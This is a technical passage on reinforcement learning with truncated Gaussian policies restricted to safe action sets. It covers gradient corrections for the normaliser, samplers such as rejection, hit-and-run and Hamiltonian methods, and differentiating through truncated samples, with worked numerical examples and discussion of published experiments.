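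The distortion is much worse in twenty dimensions. If the reward is the sum of the action's twenty components plus a constant, the correct gradient for each mean is still 0.276, but the uncorrected gradient is only 0.017.

Ratio clipping makes the distortion worse. Nearly all the uncorrected ratios are now below 0.8, the lower end of PPO's usual band. At these ratios, PPO ignores actions with negative advantages, as if their probability had already been reduced enough, but still uses those with positive advantages. With only positive advantages in use, the missing term pulls the means inward. The gradient is then about −0.17, so PPO would stall well before the means reached 0.6.

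### Scoring every proposal

The learner can avoid computing $Z$ by treating each redraw as another decision. If the policy proposes $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ and only $u_N$ is safe, the probability density of the whole sequence is the product of the $\pi_\theta(u_i \mid s)$. Its score is the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_i \mid s).$$

Multiplying this sum by the return gives an unbiased gradient estimate. The sum matches the truncated policy's score on average because the rejected proposals contribute the missing term, $-\nabla_\theta \log Z$. There are $(1-Z)/Z$ rejected proposals on average, and their scores average $-\nabla_\theta Z/(1-Z)$, so multiplying the two gives that term. In code, the learner replaces the log-probability of the accepted action with the sum of the log-probabilities of all the proposals.

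Summing the scores of all the proposals makes the gradient estimate noisier, because the rejected proposals have no effect on what happens next. The expected number of proposals is $1/Z$, so the average squared size of the summed score is $1/Z$ times that of a single Gaussian score. In the numerical problem, it is 1.60, compared with 0.28 for the truncated policy's score. At $\mu = 3$, the two values are 44 and 0.11.

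A less noisy alternative also works without $Z$. After choosing the action to execute, the learner draws a second safe action from the same policy, does not execute it, and subtracts its original score from that of the first action. The second score equals $\nabla_\theta \log Z$ on average, so the difference is correct on average. The extra draw requires computing time but no interaction with the environment, and averaging over several draws reduces the noise further.

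The table compares single estimates of the gradient for $\mu$. The exact baseline is 10.14.

| Score | Average, no baseline | Std. dev. | Average, exact baseline | Std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, accepted action only | −3.33 | 5.1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Truncated policy, exact $Z$ | 0.28 | 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Sum over all proposals | 0.28 | 12.8 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Accepted action minus a second safe draw | 0.28 | 7.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

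With an exact baseline, the uncorrected score gives an unbiased gradient estimate, but a noisier one than the truncated policy's score gives. Including $\log Z$ is therefore worthwhile even when the critic is excellent.

Summing over all proposals is a poor fit for repeated updates. The probability ratio for the whole sequence is a product with one factor per proposal, and the number of proposals has no upper limit. Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues (2019), in *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, studied such products in programs that contain rejection loops. They proved that the product gives correct averages but has infinite variance if

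$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u)}\right)^{2} \mathbf{1}\{u \text{ is unsafe}\}\right] \ge 1.$$

This is their condition in the notation used here. In the one-dimensional problem, the left side is 0.43 when $\mu$ moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and it reaches 1 when $\mu$ moves by about 0.56. If a twenty-dimensional policy redraws the whole action whenever any component is unsafe, the left side is already 1.22 when every mean moves by 0.1. Redrawing each component separately avoids this when the safe set is a box and the components are independent.

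Naderiparizi and colleagues keep only the accepted proposal's ratio and multiply it by estimates of $Z_{\text{old}}$ and $1/Z_{\text{new}}$. They estimate $Z_{\text{old}}$ by the share of safe actions among fresh draws from the old policy, and $1/Z_{\text{new}}$ by the average number of draws the new policy needs to produce a safe action. The two estimates are independent, so their product is correct on average, and they do not add infinite variance. The researchers also tested a version that drops the correction, as a software package did at the time, and labelled it "biased".

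These estimates give the value of PPO's ratio. To differentiate the ratio, the learner also needs $\nabla_\theta \log Z_{\text{new}}$, which it can estimate by averaging the original scores of safe draws from the new policy.

### Rejections as steps in the task

Rejected proposals can also be treated as steps in the task. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, record each one as a step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty. The policy in this augmented task is the original distribution, so its ordinary log-probability and entropy are correct without $Z$.

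The objective is different, however, because each rejection adds a penalty and delays all later rewards, which discounts them. Hung and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy for the original task remains optimal in the augmented one, since it never proposes an unsafe action. If ordinary steps had negative rewards and the penalty were small, an agent could do better by proposing unsafe actions forever and never moving.

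The method builds on SAC and is trained for a range of penalty weights at once, so none has to be chosen in advance. On HalfCheetah, its average return over five seeds was 8,380, compared with 6,080 for FOCOPS, a method for limiting long-term costs, with projection added. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the rejected proposals, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

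### Computing or approximating Z

For a Gaussian with independent components and a box-shaped safe set, $Z$ is a product of differences between cumulative probabilities. An automatic-differentiation library can differentiate $\log Z$ directly, and the truncated policy's entropy also has a closed form.

For more complicated sets, $Z$ has to be approximated. Suttle and colleagues propose estimating it by sampling actions uniformly from the safe set, averaging the policy's density over them and multiplying by the set's volume. Differentiating each term in the average gives an estimate of $\nabla_\theta Z$. Both estimates are unbiased, but dividing the second by the first gives an estimate of $\nabla_\theta \log Z$ that is biased when the number of samples is finite.

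In 2026, Stolz and colleagues proposed replacing a convex safe set with a box when computing $Z$, while still sampling actions from the true set. They tried three versions:

- The inner version uses a large box that fits inside the safe set, so its $Z$ is too low.
- The outer version uses the smallest box that contains the safe set, so its $Z$ is too high.
- The combined version averages the two values of $Z$, with weight $1/2^d$ on the outer one in $d$ dimensions.

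On 6,000 randomly generated Gaussians and polytopes (sets with flat sides) in two to six dimensions, the combined version had the lowest median error in $Z$. The outer version had the highest error in three or more dimensions.

An approximation of $Z$ can be wrong and still give the right gradient. If it is always twice the true $Z$, for example, its logarithm has the correct gradient, and the ratio $Z_{\text{old}}/Z_{\text{new}}$ is also correct. The table shows the approximations when the safe set is a disc of radius 1, the inner box is a square, and the policy has mean (0.5, 0) and standard deviation 1 in each direction.

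| Version | $Z$ | Gradient of $\log Z$ for the first mean |
|---|---|---|
| True disc | 0.357 | −0.386 |
| Inner square | 0.244 | −0.423 |
| Outer square | 0.426 | −0.356 |
| Combined | 0.289 | −0.398 |

The values of $Z$ are off by 19% to 32%, but the gradients only by 3% to 9%.

For safe sets with holes or separate parts, Stolz and colleagues suggest using a union of boxes. Their entropy formula for this case adds up the entropies of the policy truncated to each box, but it omits the weights for each box's share of the probability, which the correct formula includes. Their problem statement also omits the logarithm from the gradient of $Z$, although their approximation of the log-probability includes it.

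### Exact and uncorrected scores compared

Stolz and colleagues also tested whether the correction matters in training, using PPO and SAC on three tasks with ten runs per setting. In Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D, an agent had to reach a goal among several obstacles in two and three dimensions. In the third task, a simulated quadrotor had to hold its position despite disturbances.

Every version sampled its actions from a truncated policy. For box-shaped safe sets, the experiments compared the truncated policy's exact log-probabilities and entropies with those of the original Gaussian. For polytopes, they compared the three approximations with the original Gaussian.

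In both Seeker tasks, PPO and SAC failed or struggled to learn with the uncorrected quantities. The outer approximation gave the best results in Seeker-2D with both algorithms, and SAC with the outer approximation had the highest returns in Seeker-3D. On the quadrotor with boxes, the exact version had the highest return with PPO and was among the best with SAC. Without the correction, PPO made some initial progress on this task and then failed, and SAC learned nothing.

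The exception was PPO on the quadrotor with polytopes, where the uncorrected version did slightly better than all three approximations. With SAC on the same task, the uncorrected version learned at first and then stopped improving.

The paper gives two explanations for the generally poor results of the uncorrected version. One is that its gradient does not depend on $Z$ and may therefore point in the wrong direction. This agrees with the derivation above if something prevents the missing term from cancelling. The possible causes are a learned critic, an entropy bonus and several updates per batch of data, and the PPO runs had all three.

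Their other explanation is that truncation often selects actions with very low probability under the original Gaussian, which "can result in a small policy gradient". This doesn't follow for the score-function estimator, which uses the gradient of the log-probability. For a Gaussian, that gradient grows with distance from the mean. At $\mu = 3$ in the numerical problem, accepted actions have a low density, but their uncorrected scores average −2.37. The gradient estimate is then more likely to be too large than too small. Slow learning could still come from the faulty entropy bonus, because a wider Gaussian has smaller scores.

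The training settings allow a rough check of which error mainly caused the failures. PPO made five passes over each batch on the quadrotor, four in Seeker-2D and one in Seeker-3D. The entropy bonus weight was also highest on the quadrotor, at 0.022, compared with 0.001 and 0.005 in the Seeker tasks. If repeated passes or the entropy bonus were the main cause, the uncorrected version should have done worst on the quadrotor. It failed there with boxes but not with polytopes, and it also failed in Seeker-3D with a single pass. Even one pass contains many updates, so the ratio error could still have contributed.

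The SAC results fit the derivation somewhat better. The bonus weight was 0.05 on the quadrotor, 0.15 in Seeker-2D and 0.36 in Seeker-3D. On the quadrotor, the uncorrected version made some progress with polytopes but learned nothing with boxes at the same weight. No run corrected only the ratio or only the entropy, so the experiments can't separate the causes.

The quadrotor exception is weak evidence against the correction, because none of the polytope versions used the exact $Z$. The paper also reports numerical problems when a small safe set makes $Z$ tiny. It suggests these problems are why the outer approximation, which overestimates $Z$, often did best in training despite its larger error.

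Tuning may also affect how well the truncated policy learns. In their 2024 experiments, Stolz and colleagues tuned PPO separately for each method, and the uncorrected truncated policy learned reasonably well. With a single obstacle, its average return was −14, compared with −71 for PPO without any restriction on actions. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, its return of −0.23 was as good as that of two other masking methods. The 2026 experiments reused settings tuned for basic PPO and SAC. The tasks and software also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the later failure better tuning would have prevented.

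Still, the exact correction beat the uncorrected version in every comparison where the safe set was a box. It also adds little computing time for boxes, so there is no good reason to leave it out there.

### Truncation intervals that move with the mean

So far the safe set has depended on the state but not on the policy's parameters. In *DiffOP* (Bian, Feng and Shi, 2024), the truncation interval also depends on the parameters. The policy solves an optimisation problem to find a planned action, then adds Gaussian noise, truncated to keep the result within a small interval centred on that action. The truncation limits exploration, while constraints in the optimisation problem represent the physical limits.

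Because the interval moves with the mean, $Z$ is constant and $\nabla_\theta \log Z$ is zero. Bian and colleagues therefore use the ordinary Gaussian score. But the edges of the distribution now depend on $\theta$, as in the example of the uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$, so the score-function formula is incomplete. For an interval from $\mu - c$ to $\mu + c$, the true gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[R(u)] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[R(u)\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right] + p(\mu + c)\,\big[R(\mu + c) - R(\mu - c)\big],$$

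where $p$ is the truncated density, which has the same value at both edges. The second term accounts for the actions that enter the interval at one end and leave it at the other.

With the reward $u + 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 1$, the true gradient is 1, since moving the mean moves every action by the same amount. The score-function term gives 0.29 and the boundary term gives the remaining 0.71. No baseline can make up for omitting the boundary term, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither term.

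Bian and colleagues set the half-width of the interval to $\beta\sigma^2$, with $\beta = 0.01$ in their experiments. If $\sigma$ were 1, their formula would give 0.00003 times the true gradient for a linear reward. Almost any smooth cost is close to linear over such a short interval, so the error shrinks the gradient by nearly the same factor for every action and hardly changes its direction. A larger step size can make up for the shrinkage. This may be why, on three simulated tasks, the method still reached lower control costs than two other learning methods based on predictive control.

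With wider intervals, the score-function term can have the wrong sign. For $c = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, $\mu = 0$ and the reward $u^3 - 0.7u$, the true gradient is 0.17 but the score-function term is −0.04, so training on that term alone would move the mean in the wrong direction. The convergence theorem in *DiffOP* treats this incomplete formula as the exact gradient, so its proof has a gap for the truncated policy.

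A designer who wants bounded noise around a moving mean can use a noise density that falls smoothly to zero at both edges and compute the score from that density. The boundary term is then zero. If the reward's derivative is available, the pathwise estimator also works, because the noise does not depend on $\mu$.

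## Drawing safe actions when rejection becomes slow

Rejection takes $1/Z$ proposals per action on average, or 1.6 in the numerical problem. But suppose an action has twenty independent components, each with the same Gaussian and the same bounds, and the safeguard redraws the whole action whenever any component is out of bounds. All twenty components are within bounds with probability $0.6247^{20}$. An action then takes about 12,200 proposals on average, and one action in a hundred takes more than 56,000. A training run of a million steps would take about 12 billion proposals.

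Training tends to make this worse, because the truncated policy's gradient keeps pushing each mean outward and the objective doesn't reward acceptance. Once every mean has reached 1, drawing an action takes 2.7 million proposals on average.

### Samplers for truncated Gaussians

Statisticians have several other ways to sample a Gaussian restricted to a set. These methods require different information about the set and provide different guarantees.

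| Method | What it needs from the safe set | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A test for whether an action is safe | Exact draws, with no limit on running time |
| Inverse-distribution sampling | A box, with independent components | Exact draws in a fixed time |
| Minimax tilting | Linear constraints, no more than there are dimensions | Exact draws, usually after few rejections |
| Gibbs sampling | The safe range of each component, given the others | Draws that become exact only in the limit |
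| Hit-and-run | The points where a line leaves the set | The same, with bounds on the number of steps for convex sets |
| Hamiltonian sampling | Linear or quadratic constraints | The same, often in few steps |

For a box, a sampler can draw each component directly. If $F$ is the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, $l$ and $u$ are the bounds and $y$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, the action is

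$$a = F^{-1}\big(F(l) + y\,[F(u) - F(l)]\big).$$

In the numerical problem, $F(l)$ is 0.067 and $F(u)$ is 0.691, so $y = 0.5$ gives an action of 0.19. Sampling twenty components takes twenty uniform numbers, however far the means have drifted. When a mean lies far below the interval, $F(l)$ and $F(u)$ can both round to 1 in code. Working with upper-tail probabilities avoids this.

If linear constraints tie the components together, drawing them one after another, each from its Gaussian truncated to the range that the earlier ones leave open, always gives a safe action but samples from the wrong distribution. An example is the triangle $0 \le a_2 \le a_1 \le 1$ with a Gaussian so wide that it is almost flat there. Drawing $a_1$ first puts about half of the actions at $a_1 < 0.5$. The correct share is about a quarter, because only a quarter of the triangle's area lies there.

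*The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) corrects this with a method called *minimax tilting*. It still draws the components in sequence, but it shifts the mean of each one-dimensional Gaussian and then accepts or rejects the whole draw. The acceptance probability is proportional to the ratio of the target density to the density that produced the draw. The method chooses the shifts that minimize the largest possible value of this ratio, which keeps acceptance likely. The accepted draws are exact and independent, and Botev reports high acceptance rates in more than 100 dimensions. The same calculation gives an unbiased estimate of $Z$.

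Minimax tilting has two drawbacks for a learning agent. Its set-up does not allow more constraints than dimensions, which excludes a box with extra linear constraints. The sampler also has to solve an optimisation problem before its first draw from a distribution. A statistician who wants thousands of draws from one distribution solves this problem once, but a policy usually needs one draw per state, and its mean and safe set change with the state, so it usually has to solve a new problem for each draw.

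The remaining samplers in the table are Markov chains. Each starts at a safe action and repeatedly moves it at random so that the action's distribution approaches the truncated policy.

*Gibbs sampling* redraws one component at a time from its one-dimensional truncated Gaussian, with the others held fixed. It is slow when the safe set is narrow and diagonal. Pakman and Paninski (2012), in *Exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Truncated Multivariate Gaussians*, give the example of a Gaussian centred at (4, 4) and restricted to the wedge $x \le y \le 1.1x$. From the point (2, 2.1), a redraw of $y$ must land between 2 and 2.2, so the chain takes many small steps to reach the region where most of the probability lies.

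*Hit-and-run* can move in any direction. One step goes as follows:

1. From the current safe action $x$, choose a direction $e$ at random.
2. Find where the line through $x$ in that direction leaves the safe set on each side.
3. Restrict the policy's density to the segment between those points. For a Gaussian policy, this gives a one-dimensional truncated Gaussian.
4. Draw the next action from it by inverse-distribution sampling.

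Suppose the safe set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the policy has mean (0.5, 0) and standard deviation 1 in each direction. A hit-and-run step from the origin along the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a segment of length 2 to sample from. The policy's density along that line is a Gaussian centred 0.3 from the origin. A uniform random number of 0.5 picks the median of this Gaussian truncated to the segment, which moves the action to about (0.07, 0.09). Lörler and Oberdörster (2026) note in *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity* that hit-and-run becomes Gibbs sampling if it chooses only among the coordinate directions.

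### How many steps hit-and-run needs

Theorems about these chains measure error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Zhang (2026) proved in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that hit-and-run needs roughly $N^2$ steps in $N$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, to sample uniformly from a convex set that is about equally wide in all directions. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024) cites experiments on well-rounded polytopes in which the number of steps grew at the same rate.

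Zhang's theorem requires a *warm start*, meaning that the starting point is random and its density is nowhere more than a fixed multiple of the target's. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a chain that always starts from the centre of the safe set. An older theorem by Lovász and Vempala does, but its bound grows with the square of the ratio of the set's length to its width. A designer can often avoid this growth by rescaling the set first.

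Lörler and Oberdörster extended the theory to distributions that are far from convex. They obtained the same bound for a long, thin Gaussian and for that Gaussian bent into a semicircle. But their theorem needs a smooth density over the whole space, so it does not cover a policy truncated at a safety limit.

In their 2024 experiments, Stolz and colleagues ran $N^3$ steps for every $N$-dimensional action, which is 8 steps in two dimensions, 216 in six and 8,000 in twenty. For the twenty-dimensional problem, 8,000 steps hardly improve on 12,200 rejections, since each step takes more computation than a proposal. But the number of steps stays at 8,000 when the means reach 1 and rejection needs millions of proposals. The $N^3$ rule is based on a theorem's growth rate, which omits a constant factor and logarithms, so it does not guarantee that 8 steps are enough in two dimensions.

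### Exact Hamiltonian sampling

Pakman and Paninski treat the action as the position of a particle. The sampler gives the particle a random velocity $v$ and lets it move under a force that pulls it towards the policy's mean. With a standard deviation of 1 and a starting point $x_0$, its position at time $t$ is

$$x(t) = \mu + v\sin t + (x_0 - \mu)\cos t.$$

When the particle reaches the edge of the safe set, it bounces off. After a fixed time, its position becomes the next action, and the sampler draws a new velocity. The method is called "exact" because a formula gives the particle's motion, so the sampler doesn't need to approximate it with small time steps. The draws can still depend on the starting point.

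In the numerical problem, suppose the particle starts at 0 with velocity 1.2. It hits the bound at 1 after 0.79 time units and bounces back with velocity −1.2. At time $\pi/2$ it is at 0.01. Without the bound, its position then would have been $\mu + v$, a fresh draw that doesn't depend on the starting position.

On the narrow wedge, the Hamiltonian sampler with this travel time produced the equivalent of about 5,800 independent draws per second, compared with 240 for Gibbs sampling. With a travel time of $\pi/10$, it produced only about 300. These figures measure how precisely many successive draws estimate an average, and some of that precision comes from successive draws whose errors cancel. They therefore overstate the benefit to a policy that takes one draw per state. That benefit depends on how close the sampler's last position is to a correct draw.

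### Boundary rules that sample the wrong distribution

A simpler chain proposes a small random move from the current action and checks whether the result is safe. How the chain handles unsafe moves determines which distribution it samples.

For example, a motor might have four allowed settings, 1 to 4, and a target distribution that gives each a probability of 25%. At each step, the chain proposes a move of −2, −1, +1 or +2 with equal probability. The table shows how often the chain visits each setting in the long run.

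| Rule for an invalid move | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put and count the current setting again | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Redraw until the move is valid | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Clip to the nearest setting | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Reflect off walls at 0.5 and 4.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Redrawing makes the chain leave the end settings too quickly. From setting 1, half of the proposed moves are invalid, and a chain that stayed put after each invalid move would count setting 1 again. Clipping has the opposite effect because it turns every overshoot into a visit to an end setting.

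In *Bounded target support* (Xi'an, 2011), a post on a statistics blog, a reader asks what to do when a Gaussian proposal gives a negative value for a parameter that must be positive. The answer is to stay put. Redrawing also works if the chain then applies a *Hastings correction*. Let $Z(x)$ be the probability that a move proposed from $x$ is valid. For a flat target, the chain should accept a redrawn move from $x$ to $y$ with probability $\min(1, Z(x)/Z(y))$ and otherwise stay put. From setting 1 to setting 2, this is $\tfrac12 / \tfrac34$, or two thirds. (If the target is not flat, the ratio also includes the target probability of $y$ divided by that of $x$.)

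Ordinary rejection needs no such correction, even though it also redraws until it finds a safe action. Its proposals all come from the same policy distribution, so $Z$ is the same for every draw and the ratio is 1. The error arises when someone reuses the redrawing loop in a chain whose proposals depend on the current position.

*Langevin* samplers can also either clip or reflect unsafe actions. Each step moves the action slightly up the gradient of the log-density and adds Gaussian noise. If the result is unsafe, the projected version moves it to the nearest safe point, and the reflected version bounces it back. For a step $s$ and a flat wall with unit normal $n$, *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (2023) gives the reflected step as $s - 2\langle s,n\rangle n$, which reverses only the part perpendicular to the wall.

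*Mirror Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that projection always sends these samples to the boundary. For a flat target on the interval from −1 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, about 3% of the samples end up on each bound. Halving the noise roughly halves that share, but the chain then needs about four times as many steps to cross the interval.

With small enough steps, the projected version still approaches the right distribution. Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015), in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo*, proved a bound of about $N^7$ steps for uniform sampling from a convex set. Reflection is usually more accurate at the same step size. *Simplest random walk for approximating Robin boundary value problems and ergodic limits* (2020) reviews results in which the error of a projection scheme shrinks with the square root of the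 time step, while that of a reflection scheme shrinks in proportion to the time step. A Gaussian policy on a convex set needs neither version because it can use hit-and-run, which has no step size to choose.

### Unfinished chains and fallback actions

The score of the truncated policy is correct only if the executed actions come from that policy. A chain that stops too early is still too likely to be at its starting point. If the motor's chain starts at setting 1 and stays put on invalid moves, after two steps it has a 37.5% probability of being at setting 1 and a 12.5% probability of being at setting 4. Its total variation distance from the truncated policy halves with each step and falls below 1% after six steps.

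In the numerical problem, a sampler at a distance of 1% from the truncated policy can shift the average gradient estimate by up to 0.20 if the learner uses no baseline, while the true gradient is only 0.28. With the exact baseline, the shift is at most 0.013. The constant in the reward again causes most of the shift, so checking the average score gives some warning. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the actions change gives more warning.

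The learner can also add up the scores of the chain's steps, because each hit-and-run step is a draw from a one-dimensional truncated Gaussian with a known density. This sum gives an unbiased gradient for the sampler as it runs, even if the chain has not converged, provided the starting point and directions do not depend on $\theta$. The estimate becomes noisier with more steps, much as it does when the learner scores every rejected proposal.

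Fallback actions cause a larger error. A robot has limited time to act, so designers often cap the number of proposals and, if all of them are rejected, execute an action known to be safe. With a cap of $M$, the fallback has probability $(1-Z)^M$. In the twenty-dimensional problem, a cap of 100 would make 99% of the executed actions fallbacks.

Suppose the mean in the one-dimensional problem has reached 3, the cap is 100 proposals and the fallback action is 0. About 10% of the executed actions are then fallbacks. They earn less than the average accepted action, and moving the mean further out makes them more frequent, so the true gradient is −0.25. Code that scores every executed action under the truncated policy gives an average of +0.13, even with an exact baseline, so it pushes the mean outward and makes fallbacks more common. Scoring all the proposals, including the rejected ones, gives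 the correct average of −0.25.

### Rejection first, then hit-and-run

In 2026, Stolz and colleagues proposed replacing the fallback action with a second sampler. Their method tries rejection up to 100 times and switches to hit-and-run if every proposal is unsafe. Both samplers target the truncated policy, so the switch itself adds no bias. If hit-and-run has an error of $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the hybrid's error is $(1-Z)^{100}\,\varepsilon$, where $Z$ is the probability that a proposal is safe. The remaining error is concentrated in states where the policy almost never proposes a safe action.

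They timed the samplers on their 6,000 random Gaussians and polytopes, taking ten draws from each. Hit-and-run had a clearly higher median time than the other methods, but its times varied little. Pure rejection was sometimes extremely slow. The hybrid avoided those very slow cases and also had a lower median time in the lower dimensions. The test stopped at six dimensions, and we can't tell from the timings whether the chains ran long enough.

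The computation needed for each proposal depends on how the code represents the safe set. For a polytope with $m$ flat sides, the safety test evaluates $m$ inequalities. For a *zonotope*, a symmetric polytope common in reachability analysis, it solves a linear programme. Hit-and-run has to find two boundary points at every step.

If the safe set consists of separate convex parts, the sampler can draw a part in proportion to its share of the policy's probability, then draw an action within it. For other non-convex sets, Stolz and colleagues recommend limiting the number of rejection attempts and using a fallback action if none succeeds. They acknowledge that this introduces bias.

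### Training the policy to propose safe actions

Hung and colleagues address the low acceptance rate itself by penalizing rejected proposals, which trains the policy to make fewer of them. They store these proposals in a separate memory so that the many rejections early in training do not crowd out real experience.

In the twenty-dimensional problem, moving every mean back to 0 would only reduce the average number of proposals to about 2,100. Halving the standard deviations as well would reduce it to 2.5. A penalty on rejections therefore has to make the policy less random, which also reduces exploration near the bounds.

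Hung and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, a communication network and two bicycle-sharing systems. They measured acceptance by sampling 100 actions at each step of the test episodes. The table compares the average share of safe actions for their method, SAC with projection and a penalty, and the Frank–Wolfe method of Lin and colleagues.

| Task | SAC with projection | Frank–Wolfe | Penalised rejection |
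|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 40% | 99% | 99% |
| Hopper at a set speed | 60% | 94% | 80% |
| Reacher | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 78% | 97% | 78% |
| Ant | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| Network | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| Bicycles, 3 stations | 28% | 73% | 72% |
| Bicycles, 5 stations | 31% | 84% | 77% |

At these rates, rejection typically needs only one or two proposals per state. The Frank–Wolfe method proposed safe actions at least as reliably as Hung and colleagues' method on most tasks, but they report that their method reached higher returns and needed far less computing. A million evaluation steps on HalfCheetah took 57 seconds with their method, compared with 180 for Frank–Wolfe and 254 for SAC with projection. Their method also had the best return and acceptance rate on a larger network with a twenty-dimensional action, where twenty data flows share thirty links of limited capacity.

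Varying the penalty's size between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference. Its weight relative to the reward mattered more. Training for a range of weights achieved both high returns and high acceptance, while versions trained with a single fixed weight did not.

At these acceptance rates, sampling and scoring can still be somewhat mismatched. On HalfCheetah, the acceptance rate averaged 78% across the five runs with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so some rates were much lower. During testing, Hung and colleagues also projected unsafe actions onto the safe set instead of redrawing them. This makes almost no difference on Ant, where nearly every proposal is safe, but when a quarter of the proposals are unsafe, it gives the tested policy lumps of probability on the boundary that the truncated policy does not have.

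## Differentiating through a truncated sample

SAC and other pathwise learners need the derivative of the executed action with respect to the policy's parameters. This derivative is easy to compute for a plain Gaussian, because the action is $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ never changes. With truncation, the distribution of the accepted noise depends on the policy's parameters. In the numerical problem, the sampler accepts only noise between −1.5 and 0.5, and if $\mu$ rises to 0.6, that range becomes −1.6 to 0.4.

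### What the fixed-noise derivative leaves out

Suppose the code keeps the accepted noise and differentiates $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ as before. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is then 1 for every sample. But moving $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the truncated policy's average action only from 0.144 to 0.172, which is a slope of about 0.28. The exact slope is the truncated policy's variance divided by $\sigma^2$, as the score-function formula shows:

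$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[a] = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(a, \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\sigma^2} = 0.28.$$

To find the missing part, let $q(a)$ be the value of action $a$ in a fixed state, $J$ its average under the truncated policy, $p$ the truncated density, and $l$ and $h$ the lower and upper bounds. With $\varphi$ for the standard Gaussian density, the average is

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\int_{(l-\mu)/\sigma}^{(h-\mu)/\sigma} q(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

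The mean appears inside $q$, in both limits and in $Z$. Differentiating all of them gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mu} = \mathbb{E}[q'(a)] - p(h)\,[q(h)-J] + p(l)\,[q(l)-J].$$

In the numerical problem the three terms are 1, −0.48 and −0.24, and code that holds the noise fixed computes only the first. The other two account for redrawing. If $\mu$ rose by 0.01, an action at 0.995 would move to 1.005, and the sampler would reject it and draw another.

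Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, proved a general result of this kind for probability models that contain jumps. The boundary can affect the gradient even though a sample almost never lands exactly on it. In their example, a model with one jump, the usual pathwise gradient at one parameter setting is exactly zero, while the true gradient is about −4.2.

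The error also affects SAC's entropy bonus, even when the code includes the correct $\log Z$:

| Derivative | True value | With the noise held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, for $\mu$ | 0.28 | 1 |
| Average reward, for $\sigma$ | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Entropy, for $\mu$ | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| Entropy, for $\sigma$ | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The faulty derivatives roughly triple the entropy terms but increase the reward term in the gradient for $\sigma$ by only half. As a result, the entropy bonus in this example starts to widen the policy at a weight of 0.87, rather than at 1.7 as it does with the correct derivatives.

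If the critic's slope has the same sign everywhere, the fixed-noise gradient for a single mean at least has the right sign. A steep drop in the critic near a bound can reverse that sign. Suppose the critic has a slope of 1 up to an action of 0.9 and −29 from there to 1. The true gradient for $\mu$ is +0.21, but the fixed-noise gradient is −0.73, because it gives full weight to actions close to the bound, which barely move when $\mu$ changes.

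Comparing the average action at two nearby values of $\mu$ catches this mistake, but checking that the average score is zero or adding a constant to the reward does not.

### Why clipping does not have this problem

A clipped action is $\mathrm{clip}(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)$, and the code never discards any noise. For every $\varepsilon$, the action is a continuous function of $\mu$ with kinks at the bounds. Its derivative is 1 when the proposal lands inside the bounds and 0 for the 38% of samples that land outside, so the average is 0.625, which is the clipped policy's true gradient.

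The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.48, which is higher than for an unbounded Gaussian, and fewer samples contribute to it as the mean drifts. At $\mu = 3$, only 2.3% of samples contribute, and about a quarter of batches of 64 contain no contributing sample.

When the policy's mean is far outside the action bounds, truncation preserves a larger gradient than clipping if the code differentiates through the truncation correctly. At $\mu = 5$, the true gradient is about 0.05 for the truncated policy and 0.00003 for the clipped one.

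### Two correct derivatives in one dimension

The first method is to differentiate the inverse-distribution sampler, which computes each action from a uniform random number $y$ and the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function $F$. The distribution of $y$ does not depend on the policy, so the code can hold $y$ fixed. But it must differentiate through $F(l)$, $F(h)$ and $F^{-1}$, which all depend on $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

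The second route avoids the inverse function. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, start from the truncated policy's own distribution function,

$$F_T(a) = \frac{F(a)-F(l)}{F(h)-F(l)} = y.$$

If $\mu$ changes and $y$ stays fixed, $a$ must move so that the equation still holds. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\mu$ gives

$$p(a)\,\frac{da}{d\mu} + \frac{\partial F_T}{\partial \mu} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da}{d\mu} = -\frac{1}{p(a)}\,\frac{\partial F_T}{\partial \mu}.$$

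For a Gaussian with density $\pi$, both routes lead to

$$\frac{da}{d\mu} = 1 - \frac{(1-y)\,\pi(l) + y\,\pi(h)}{\pi(a)}.$$

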